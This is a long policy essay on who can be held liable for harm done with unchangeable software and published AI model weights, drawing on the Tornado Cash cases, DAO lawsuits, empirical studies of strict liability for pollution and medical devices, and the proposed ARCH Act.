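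Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court did not decide whether OFAC could blacklist Tornado Cash as an entity. The ruling is also limited to contracts that nobody can change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) draws attention to this limit, which gives developers an awkward incentive. A developer who keeps the power to block a thief may leave her program open to sanctions, but she can put it outside this statute by giving up that power permanently.

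In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the trial court that OFAC had removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist on 21 March 2025. The department cited its own review of the "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. It did not concede that it had lacked the authority to blacklist Tornado Cash. The users pressed for a judgment anyway, and in April 2025 the trial court barred the government from enforcing the original designation.

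### Prosecuting the founders

Authorities could identify and prosecute the founders of Tornado Cash, unlike its pools. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. It found that thieves had laundered $1.2 billion from 36 hacks through Tornado Cash, and $2.2 billion on a broader count. Pertsev argued that users were responsible for any abuse and that the design made it impossible for him to prevent it. The judges answered that he and his co-founders had chosen that design, and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so.

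This reasoning avoids the incapacitation gap because the judges considered what Pertsev could have done before he gave up control, and the fact that he kept working on the tool while he knew thieves were using it. A developer in the Netherlands therefore can't count on escaping liability by making a program unchangeable, although that step defeated the sanctions in the United States.

Critics think the court was too quick to hold Pertsev responsible for what the program did. According to Bijzonder Strafrecht's *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, the judgment left unclear what Pertsev did, what he knew about particular deposits, and whether he knew it when he acted. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether a programmer should be responsible forever for what strangers do with code he cannot change. *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), a report by the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund,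 quotes her comparing him to a carmaker whose car is used as a getaway vehicle. The comparison leaves out that Pertsev kept improving the features that helped criminals after reading about their crimes. Pertsev has been out of detention since early 2025 to prepare his appeal. By mid-2026 the court had not set a date, and the organisers of a panel on the case hoped for a hearing in 2027.

American prosecutors charged the other two founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* reports that after a four-week trial in New York, a jury found Storm guilty on 6 August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. His retrial is due in April 2027. The one charge the jury agreed on concerns a conduct rule, the licence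 requirement, rather than any harm the business did.

Congress has considered protecting these developers. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Clarity Act, a broad bill on cryptocurrency markets. The House version would have prevented regulators from treating developers as money transmitters if they do not control customers' funds. The bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when a motion to advance it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The dispute was largely about other matters, including President Trump's own crypto profits and the effect on small banks. White (2026), in *Issue 110*, welcomed the failure because she thought the bill would have locked in deregulation. The two main market regulators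 have since gone ahead with friendlier rules, which a later administration could reverse.

These cases have done little for the people whose money was stolen. The Dutch court kept Pertsev's Porsche and about €1.9 million of his cryptocurrency, which is roughly a thousandth of the $2.2 billion that the court found thieves had laundered. He may have had other assets, but no ordinary programmer could have repaid even the victims of the Axie Infinity theft. Pertsev was judgment-proof for losses on this scale, and prison was the only heavy penalty available.

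### Members and website operators

If a program has no owner, a court might instead collect from the people who vote on how it is run. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, tried this with Ooki DAO, a group running a platform for trading with borrowed money. Two founders had passed its control from their company to the DAO in 2021. In September 2022, the CFTC settled with the founders and the company for $250,000 and sued the DAO.

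A federal court in California allowed the CFTC to deliver the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post in its forum. The court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a type of group that can be sued under its own name. Nobody appeared to defend it, so in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut its website. The case is a weak precedent because it was undefended. A judgment against a group of anonymous token holders is also hard to collect, though the founders, who were identifiable, had already agreed to pay.

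A lawsuit against Lido DAO came closer to reaching defendants who could pay large damages. Lido pools customers' ether so that they can earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms. In November 2024 another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, held that the investor's allegations, if true, would make Lido a general partnership, in which each partner is personally liable for the business's debts. He let the claims proceed against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly because the complaint plausibly alleged that they had helped to run Lido. He dismissed the claims against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because the complaint alleged too little about its involvement. The ruling was preliminary, and the investor still had to prove his allegations.

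Treating a project as a general partnership gives a plaintiff somebody rich to sue, who would otherwise be missing because of the accountability gap. But it also gives investors a reason to leave running the project to others, because an investment firm that votes to add a safety feature looks more like a partner than one that never votes.

Courts have been more cautious about companies that provide a website that people use to reach a smart contract. Uniswap Labs runs the main website for Uniswap, a set of contracts for exchanging tokens. Customers who had bought worthless tokens from unidentified sellers sued the company and its investors. Katherine Polk Failla, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the case in August 2023. She compared it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld her decision on the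 federal securities claims and sent the state-law claims back to her.

Uniswap Labs did less well against a regulator. In September 2024 it agreed to pay the CFTC $175,000 because its website had let Americans trade tokens that were leveraged bets on ether and bitcoin, even though other people had created the tokens. The company could remove such tokens from its site, so it was reasonable to hold it to a rule about what the site offered. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, similarly distinguished software from the people who control it in its 2021 guidance. It does not treat the software itself as a regulated business, but it may treat people who keep control or sufficient influence over the software as running one. Countries adopting this standard still have to decide how much influence is sufficient.

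Users who doubt that anyone would compensate them can also buy protection themselves. Members of a cover pool such as Nexus Mutual pay into a common fund, buy cover against the failure of particular smart contracts, and vote on one another's claims. Such cover has protected only a small fraction of the money in decentralised finance. It also does not suit most victims of Tornado Cash, because it protects depositors against faults in a contract they use, and most of these victims are owners of stolen coins who never chose to use the mixer.

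### Building the safeguards in

Banks and exchanges check their customers' identities, keep records and stop suspicious payments. Decentralised finance removes many of these intermediaries and their checks. In *Regulating DeFi Platforms*, Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz (2026) propose that regulators require platforms to include technical and governance tools that do the intermediaries' work, and hold accountable the people who build, operate and maintain the platforms. Because those people may be anywhere, governments would have to agree on what they expect and help one another enforce it.

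Their main example is Forsage, an investment platform whose founders American prosecutors charged in February 2023 with running a $340 million pyramid scheme. Anyone could read the code, but investors did not realise that it paid earlier participants with later participants' money. Fletcher and colleagues point out that Forsage only appeared decentralised, since its founders had tampered with the contracts. It therefore shows why regulators should look for hidden controllers, but it is a weaker example of the harder problem, because ordinary fraud law already applied to the founders. The accused are Russian nationals, and prosecutors did not have them in custody.

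For a program like Tornado Cash, the proposal would place the duty on developers before launch, while they can still change the code. They could, for instance, have built in a check that refused deposits from addresses known to hold stolen money. This also answers much of de Boer's objection about developers being responsible forever, because they would be liable for launching without the check, whether or not they could add one later.

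Developers can still avoid the rule by launching anonymously or moving abroad. André Omietanski, the general counsel of the crypto company Aztec Labs, told the same panel as de Boer that uncertainty over liability would drive developers out of the Netherlands and the European Union. He has an interest in saying so because his company would bear the cost, but his prediction is plausible for work that people can do from a laptop.

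Checks can also exclude honest users. Bota Jardemalie, a human rights lawyer from Kazakhstan who has political asylum, argued that authoritarian governments use Western financial standards against their critics. A check against a list of stolen coins would not affect most of these critics, but a requirement to identify every user would. Lawmakers would have to decide which of banks' traditional functions a platform needs, and a small team cannot perform all of them.

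Someone can also copy the code and delete the check. But a copied mixer starts with an empty pool and hides nobody until other people join. Honest users have little reason to leave a lawful pool for one that exists to avoid the check, so a thief would have trouble finding a crowd to hide in.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The sanctions on Tornado Cash made the mixer less useful to criminals partly by frightening off everyone else. A rule that frightened honest people away from an open model would not make it less useful to a fraudster, because a copy with its safeguards removed works just as well if nobody else uses the model. Built-in safeguards are weaker in an open model for the same reason. Anyone with the weights can train them away, whereas a check in an unchangeable contract is permanent.

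Each use of Tornado Cash also depends on strangers, because builders, proposers and nodes have to process every payment. Even so, payments still went through when most large builders refused to process them. An AI model running on a fraudster's own laptop needs nobody else's help once it has been downloaded. Regulators could press the sites that host open models to remove one, but that wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

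A thief usually has to move stolen cryptocurrency through an exchange before spending it as ordinary money. Exchanges have offices, licences and bank accounts, so regulators can reach them, and some blocked Tornado Cash addresses soon after the sanctions. An AI model's output needs no such conversion, so a fake face is useful as soon as it is generated.

The retired woman's $80,000, however, has to leave her bank, and if the fraudster takes it in cryptocurrency, he will probably need an exchange at some point. Regulators can therefore use banks and exchanges against AI-assisted fraud, as they do against laundering, without knowing which model produced the face. This doesn't help when the misuser isn't after money, as when somebody makes sexual images of a classmate.

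The other major difference is that Ethereum has a public ledger. The Dutch court used it to trace money from 36 thefts, and the New York Fed's researchers used it to count deposits week by week. Running a model locally leaves no public trace. Hu and Rong point out that a regulator monitoring data centres would not notice a model with 27 billion parameters running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. If a government banned an open model, researchers could count downloads from the main hosting sites, but they could not find out whether people used it less, or by how much, so they could not tell whether the ban had worked.

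An AI service hosted abroad is closer to the crypto cases. It must find customers, keep a website online and collect payments, and each of these may depend on a company in the victim's country. The fall in Tornado Cash transactions after its websites went offline suggests that pressure on such companies could drive away many ordinary customers but leave determined ones looking for another route.

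In one respect, liability has better prospects with AI than it had with Tornado Cash. Many of the best-known open models come from large companies, such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, which have known addresses and far more money than Pertsev. An American court that found Meta or Google liable for a misuse of their models' weights could expect to collect. Hu and Rong do describe a few models whose makers are as scattered as the members of a DAO, such as Covenant-72B, which participants trained together over the public internet.

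## Does strict liability make companies more careful?

In theory, a company that pays for every accident it causes will take the right amount of care, as long as it has the money and its victims sue. Economists could check this against real accidents because many American states made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste in the 1980s and 1990s, while others kept negligence rules.

### Why the law drops the question of fault

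Courts have long applied strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. One reason is that negligence gives a careful company no incentive to do less of the activity. Suppose a company trucks explosives through a town, and even with a careful driver each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that does $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $1,000 a trip. Under negligence, the company will make a trip that earns it $600, because the townspeople bear the risk. Under strict liability, it will cancel the trip or find a road around the town.

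Strict liability also means that victims don't have to prove carelessness, which is hard when most of the evidence is in the company's own files. Superfund, the federal law on polluted sites that Congress passed in 1980, works this way. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) explains that a company whose waste turns up at a site cannot escape liability by showing that it followed industry standards. If nobody can separate the polluters' contributions, the government may collect the whole cost from any one of them, a rule called joint and several liability.

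Strict liability gives a firm a reason to be careful, because a careful firm has fewer accidents to pay for. Insurers told a congressional agency in 1987 that strict liability undermines care, because a careful firm owes as much after an accident as a careless one. Their argument is stronger if a firm's premium stays the same however careful it is.

### State laws on hazardous waste

Superfund deals mainly with the worst sites. Most states passed similar laws for the rest, and the number imposing strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used these differences to study chemical spills. They counted the spills in a federal emergency database for each state and year from 1987 to 1995. The database recorded 12,662 releases of acid, 5,995 of ammonia and 3,412 of chlorine, and they analysed those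 at fixed sites such as factories. They allowed for the number of factories and the amount of hazardous waste, and for population density and membership of environmental groups, which might affect how many spills people reported.

States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than comparable states with negligence. For industrial solvents, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for each state's mix of industries, but it remained for ammonia and chlorine. Strict liability might have made firms less careful, but people in those states might also have reported more of the spills that occurred, or companies might have moved dangerous work into smaller firms.

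Much of the gap seems to reflect how many factories the states had. Alberini and Austin analysed the two groups separately and predicted that a state with an average number of factories would have 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the strict-liability states had more factories, including an average of 5,402 with fewer than 20 workers, compared with 3,792 in the other states. When they used each group's actual factories, they predicted 15.6 spills under strict liability and 11.9 under negligence.

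Alberini and Austin (1999) counted the people injured in spills instead. Strict liability looked even worse at first, as states with it had more than twice as many injuries as comparable negligence states. When they controlled for permanent differences between states by looking at changes within each state, strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries.

The result reversed when the researchers accounted for why states had adopted strict liability. States with more past spills and injuries were more likely to have it. They therefore estimated each state's probability of having strict liability from its past spills, industries, voting, education levels and other characteristics, and used that probability in place of the actual law. They then found that a state with strict liability would have about half as many injuries as a comparable state with a negligence rule.

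The same law can appear to reduce injuries or increase them, depending on the comparison. Suppose that spills injure 100 people a year in one state and 20 in another. The more dangerous state adopts strict liability, and its injuries fall to 60. The law has cut injuries by 40%, but the state still has three times as many as its neighbour, so comparing the two states would make the law look harmful. Comparing the state with its own past avoids this mistake only if injuries would otherwise have stayed at 100. If they would have risen to 200 and the law held them to 120, the law would appear to have increased injuries by 20% when it actually prevented 80 a year.

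The reversal is plausible, but the estimate of one half is shaky. The method requires something that affects whether a state adopts strict liability but is otherwise unrelated to later injuries. Past spills don't qualify, because a state with leaky factories last year probably still has them. That would make the law look worse than it is. But a state that has just had an unusually bad year tends to improve anyway, which would make the law look better. Alberini and Austin also found that injuries in strict-liability states fell by about 10% for every five years the rule had been in force, but that check did not account for nationwide changes over the same years.

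In the version they published in 2002, Alberini and Austin concluded that strict liability makes spills less frequent and less severe. Superfund already imposed strict liability in every state, so these studies measure only the added effect of a state's own law.

Angelova and colleagues tested liability rules in a laboratory, where they could observe care directly. A participant playing a firm could pay to reduce the chance of an accident that would cost another participant money. People paid for safety more often under strict liability or negligence than under no liability, and the two rules worked equally well. But many people paid for safety even when they owed nothing for accidents, so liability made much less difference than the theory predicts. They may not have wanted to hurt somebody in the same room, a motive that is probably weaker in a company whose victims are strangers.

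### Moving the risk to a smaller company

In the strict-liability states, spills rose with the number of small factories but not with the number of large ones. Under negligence, acid spills rose with the number of large factories. Alberini and Austin found much the same pattern for injuries. Small firms may take less care under strict liability because they could not pay for a serious accident, or large companies may be giving them the riskiest work.

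Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the second of these responses among companies whose workers handled carcinogens. Cancer can appear decades after exposure, which gives a company time to move the work to another firm before anyone sues. Changes in US law around 1970 made it easier for workers to sue over such exposures. Ringleb and Wiggins found that the increase in small firms between 1967 and 1980 was especially large in the industries with the most potential liability. They estimated that the legal changes had led to roughly 20% more small corporations, according to Marchand (2016), in *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?*.

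Marchand notes that courts were also experimenting with joint and several liability at the time, so the estimate may mix the effects of two changes. Ringleb and Wiggins also counted firms rather than illnesses, so they could not tell whether workers were worse off. Marchand's own study of toxic emissions is a graduate essay and deserves less weight, but it suggests that the details of liability matter. Emissions rose in states that capped punitive damages and fell in states that limited joint and several liability. A rich defendant that owes only its own share has a reason to bring smaller polluters into the case, so those polluters may take more care.

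The contractor that made Kepone for Allied Chemical never paid its fine, which shows that a small firm can escape a penalty entirely. The case is weaker evidence that strict liability causes outsourcing, because Allied handed over production seven years before Superfund. It also shows that a contractor without money can avoid a fine for breaking a conduct rule as easily as it can avoid paying damages. Alberini and Austin give another example from Virginia. A fish kill in 1989 led officials to contamination from the Kim-Stan landfill, which faced $1.5 million in fines, filed for bankruptcy and paid $100,000.

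It is not clear how often companies shift risky work to small firms. Small factories made up about two-thirds of the total in both groups of states, and their share rose only from 67% to 70% between 1987 and 1995. This doesn't rule out risk-shifting, because companies can outsource to small firms that already exist. In 2002 Alberini and Austin suggested that small firms had specialised in riskier work without necessarily becoming more numerous. The researchers also knew how many workers each factory had but not how wealthy its owner was, and a factory with 15 workers may belong to a corporation worth billions.

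Some companies respond to liability by growing. Gormley and Matsa, in *Growing out of trouble?*, found that firms facing claims over newly identified carcinogens, especially financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that brought in a lot of cash. Buying such a business gives a firm more money to pay its victims. But share prices fell when firms announced the purchases, and managers seem to have made them mainly to protect themselves from their firms' risks.

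### When a parent company stops paying

A parent company normally risks only what it has invested in a subsidiary, so if the subsidiary causes more harm than it can pay for, the parent can usually let it go bankrupt. Superfund made the "operator" of a polluted site liable but left unclear when a parent counted as one. Appeals courts in some parts of the country held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Elsewhere, courts held them liable only in narrow circumstances, such as when they had used the subsidiary to commit fraud.

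In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company is liable as an operator only if it runs the polluting site itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are not enough. The ruling reduced parents' liability in regions that had applied broader rules and changed little in the others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in the two groups of regions. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003 and let them compare factories that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

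In the five years after the ruling, subsidiaries that had lost their parents' backing put 5% to 9% more toxic material into the ground than the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found the increase mainly among financially weak subsidiaries, as expected, since a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the time the Court heard the case.

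This is better evidence than the comparison of state laws, because the Court was not responding to worsening pollution in particular regions. The factories reported their own emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency audits the figures and can penalise false reports. The increase is modest, perhaps because other laws on toxic waste still applied.

The factories polluted more without producing more, and Akey and Appel found no clear change in employment either. The factories took less care but did not expand the dangerous activity, although the argument about activity levels implies that they would. Akey and Appel suggest that the costs of cleaning up and controlling ground pollution often don't depend on how much a factory makes. The argument probably works better where each extra trip or customer adds to the risk, as with the trucks carrying explosives.

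### Does liability discourage useful products?

Early studies did not support the business scholar Michael Porter's 1990 argument that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". One from 1993 found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent relatively more on research, although this may be because firms that do more research make riskier products. A 2017 study found that companies patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to buy safer equipment.

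Lawsuits seem to delay new products. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. While a major case was active, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the same kind. Their competitors also slowed, but by less. Applications for other kinds of device did not fall, nor did patenting. The number of new products recovered soon after the cases ended, and devices introduced during or after a case were safer than earlier ones.

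These results suggest that liability made devices safer but also caused a delay. But the average case lasted about seven years, much longer than most AI models stay in use. Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits depended on public information. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of device failures in a database that the public could not see, and manufacturers faced fewer lawsuits over those devices. Liability for AI may likewise have little effect if only the developer knows what its model has done.

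The strongest evidence that liability can suppress innovation concerns suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with the implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Suppliers to makers of silicone breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Large chemical companies earned little from selling to implant makers, and many stopped. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found a large fall in innovation in medical implants as a whole.

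In an earlier draft, Galasso and Luo estimated that implant patents fell 36% compared with patents for other medical devices, excluding jaw and breast implants. American companies' implant patents fell even compared with those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials caused the fall, rather than weaker demand for implants. DuPont's own polymer patenting did not decline. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before counting any benefit from fewer failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually after four or five years.

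### Large developers, affiliates and fine-tuners

Some legislators have proposed strict liability for AI developers. The pollution studies give some reason to expect that a large developer with plenty to lose would take more care under such a rule, such as by testing its models more thoroughly or watching its customers more closely. But a developer has less control over a fraudster who deliberately misuses its model and tries to hide it than a chemical company has over its own tanks, so the same amount of liability may prevent less harm than it does with pollution.

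A developer could also leave its riskiest service to an affiliate with few assets, rather than to an outside reseller. If courts applied the *Bestfoods* rule for polluters to AI companies, the developer could choose the affiliate's directors and approve its budget without becoming liable for its debts. The developer would be more likely to be held liable if it ran the service on its own computers. Legislators could prevent much of this by specifying when a parent must pay, which Congress failed to do in the Superfund law.

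Open weights make it easier to escape liability, because a small firm doesn't need a parent company to give it the technology. Anyone can fine-tune a published model (train it further for a particular use), and many who do are individuals or start-ups that couldn't pay the damages from a serious accident. A legislature could require them to post a bond, as Texas does with oil and gas drillers, but someone who downloads a model anonymously is unlikely to comply.

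If the law instead made the publisher pay for harm done by fine-tuners, the publisher would be in much the same position as DuPont. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, because many small innovators depend on a few large suppliers. If the publisher stopped releasing models, honest start-ups would lose access to new ones, while fraudsters could keep using the copies they already had. An exemption like the one Congress gave suppliers in 1998 would encourage publishers to keep releasing models, but the victims of a bankrupt fine-tuner would have nobody to compensate them.

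## Who can be held liable for harm done with published model weights?

The patients who sued DuPont could show which implant they had received and who had supplied its polymer. The retired woman who lost $80,000 on a video call has much less evidence to start with. Suppose an American company published the weights of a face-generating model. A hobbyist fine-tuned it to work on live video, a hosting site offered his version for download, and a business ran that version for paying customers. The fraudster either used the business's service or downloaded the model himself. Suppose also that everyone involved is in the United States, so she can sue anyone she can identify.

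Her claim against the fraudster is simple in law, because he lied to her and she lost money by believing him. Her claims against the others would mostly be for negligence, which would require her to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, that the breach caused her loss, and that a loss of this kind was foreseeable.

### Does a publisher owe strangers a duty of care?

American law generally requires people to take reasonable care not to cause physical harm, and that can include harm a criminal does with their property. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida ruling that anyone who keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A court can still hold a careless party liable when a crime comes between the careless act and the harm, if the act was careless precisely because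 someone might commit that crime.

Courts are less demanding about ordinary products than about materials like anthrax. Car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences, and judges have been wary of letting juries decide whether a shop should have refused to sell someone a gun. A face generator, which film-makers and advertisers also use, is more like a car, while a model that could help someone design a pathogen would be closer to anthrax. Ramakrishnan thinks judges should often limit developers' duties over misuse, but he calls the view that developers have no such duties indefensible.

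The retired woman also lost only money, and courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial harm, as Nobel and colleagues point out. If somebody had used a published model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the patient's family would not face this obstacle. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries, but only where the model itself behaves much like a human wrongdoer. That would not cover her case, because a man used the model as a tool to harm her.

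Publishers can also point to their open-source licences, which almost always disclaim liability, but the disclaimer should not bind an injured person who never accepted the licence. They can also argue that they gave up control over what people did with the model, and that others can remove any safeguard built into open weights. Nobel and colleagues conclude that releasing a dangerous system's components, the most irreversible form of openness, may carry the least legal risk.

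Product liability, which covers defective goods, might not help someone harmed by a published model. It applies only to commercial distribution, and Ramakrishnan thinks publishing weights for no commercial reason almost certainly falls outside it. A company that gives away a model to increase demand for something else it sells might be subject to it. Meta, for instance, has required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence for its Llama models, which suggests it had its competitors in mind.

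### Which model made the face?

Even if the publisher owed her a duty, the retired woman would have to show that its model produced the face. A company that serves a closed model can search its records, but if the fraudster ran open weights on his laptop, the best evidence is on the laptop, and the police probably won't have it unless they have caught him too. Ramakrishnan notes that, perversely, a developer can make itself harder to sue by choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence, but not strict liability, a jury can count that choice against the developer if it had no good reason to publish.

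Courts have sometimes let victims sue without identifying whose product harmed them. In 1980 the California Supreme Court considered DES, a drug that was prescribed to pregnant women and later caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them collect from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Under that rule, if the publisher had 40% of the market for face generators, it would owe the retired woman $32,000. But the DES manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas face generators differ in quality and safeguards. Download counts also include honest users and don't show which models fraudsters prefer.

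She must then show that the publisher's carelessness made a difference. She would probably struggle to show this by arguing that the publisher should have trained the model to refuse to imitate police officers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) write in *Open-Access AI* that a determined person can strip such safeguards from an open model for less than $200, and a fraudster who expects to steal $80,000 would spend that. She would do better to argue that the company should not have published the model at all, but she would have to persuade a jury that the harm outweighed all the model's honest uses. The publisher will also reply that the fraudster could have used a rival's model instead.

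Weil argues that such problems are a reason to prefer strict liability, since a victim would no longer have to connect the harm to a particular careless act. Ramakrishnan answers that courts already make this easier. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have followed the warning. Calabresi, by then a federal judge, went further in a 1998 case, holding that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

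This leniency could help the family of the patient in the hospital attack if the attacker used a model that its developer had published without testing. It would help the retired woman less, because judges relax the proof of causation when they have strong evidence that a particular defendant was careless, and nobody knows whose model she saw.

### Further down the chain

The hobbyist who fine-tuned the model for live video had a narrower purpose than the original developer, so he could more easily foresee how somebody might misuse it. If he removed a safeguard, a jury could also call that specific act careless. Ramakrishnan would not normally make the original developer pay for a fine-tuner's negligence. If a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, for example, he thinks the developer should be liable for a wrong diagnosis only if it had some reason to suspect that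 the university would be careless.

The hosting site may have a defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for information that others provide. Weights that a user uploads look more like such information than a chatbot's own answers do, but courts do not seem to have settled whether the law covers weights.

The business that runs the model has the most control over how people use it, because it can identify customers, keep records and block suspicious requests. If it advertised to scammers, as the makers of Haotian AI do, the retired woman might also sue it for knowingly helping a fraud, without having to prove a duty of care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes law professor Anat Lior, who thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may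 deserve a share because of choices they make.

| Party | Hardest thing for her to prove | Can she find it? | Could it pay $80,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A duty covering financial loss, and that its model made the face | Yes | Yes, if it is a large company |
| Fine-tuner | That the fraudster used his version | Often only as a username | Perhaps not |
| Hosting site | That Section 230 does not protect it | Yes | Probably |
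| Business running the model | That it should have noticed or prevented the fraud | Usually, if it is based in the country | If it is an established company |
| Fraudster | Who he is | Rarely | Often not, once he has moved the money |

The parties she could most easily find and collect from therefore have the best legal defences. If the fraudster downloaded the model himself, the business is no longer a possible defendant.

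### Should the publisher answer for later misuse?

Those who want publishers to pay argue that a publisher chooses to release a model, cannot reverse that choice, and is the last party with control over every copy. A company makes no such choice if somebody steals the weights, but a court could ask whether it had guarded them properly, as in the anthrax case.

Nobody can recall published weights, which is a good reason to require care before release, much as the Dutch judges did in the Tornado Cash case. But that doesn't by itself justify making a publisher that took every sensible precaution pay for any harm that follows. If several equally capable models are already available, publishing one more may add little to the danger.

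A model's publisher is not always the last party in the AI supply chain who could have stopped a fraudster. The publisher is the last when the fraudster runs the model on his own laptop, but when he rents it from a business, that business could have refused him. In either case, his victim's bank can sometimes stop the payment.

Some in the industry think liability should fall only on particular applications, and Ramakrishnan cites the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng as one of them. This view has some engineering support, since Nobel and colleagues note that adding safeguards to an application is often cheaper and more effective than retraining the underlying model. But a business that builds on an open model cannot thoroughly repair a flaw that comes from the training data or the architecture, and may need the original developer's help. More importantly, when a model is used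 for fraud, the downstream user is the fraudster, who is well placed to prevent the harm but has no wish to.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for misuse mainly because the developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its model. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Thousands of other students learn useful skills from the same model. A developer that had to pay for the theft might make the model a worse teacher for all of them.

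Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities with wide benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer would receive it whether or not its model answered a particular question, but could still be sued over each risky answer. His reply is less convincing for open weights, because publishing a model is a single decision that a government could pay for. The government would still have to estimate how much good the publication would do, which is about as hard as estimating the harm.

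Liability could also end much open publication. Nobel and colleagues fear that individuals and small teams could not afford to defend lawsuits, which would leave the field to large companies. This fear is partly supported by what happened with medical implants, where suppliers withdrew. A negligence rule would reduce the risk, although a small team might struggle to pay the legal costs of even a lawsuit it wins.

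The legal scholar Bryan Choi rejects the idea that open publication deserves an exemption from liability because it is a gift. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's charitable motive did not affect liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. A federal law on donated food, for instance, protects people who give in good faith but not those who are grossly negligent.

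Choi applied the argument to AI models in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026). He traces the supposed immunity of open-source projects to an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits and that courts have since discredited. In his view, the benefits of a donation don't remove the reasons for requiring the donor to take due care.

Choi argues persuasively that a model should not be exempt from liability merely because it is free. His comparison with donated food fits best when a model harms the person using it, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, because tainted food poisons people who eat it in the normal way. A published face generator is more like a donated kitchen knife that somebody later uses in a robbery, and the donor's generosity is not the main reason for not suing him. Food law still suggests a workable compromise, in which legislators protect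 careful publishers and leave reckless ones liable.

### What the ARCH Act would change

Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on publishers without legislation. According to Ramakrishnan, they have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than to those who sell them. Legislators can impose it by statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous, and make the developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

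The bill covers a developer that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations and develops or controls a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can work in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm. A parent company is also covered if it has day-to-day authority over how its subsidiary develops or releases models, which is close to the *Bestfoods* test for polluters.

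The bill's definition applies the threshold to the developer, although the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes it as applying to the model. Under the bill's definition, a company that has passed the threshold once could be liable for its smaller models too, and a company that has never passed it would escape liability however dangerous its model was.

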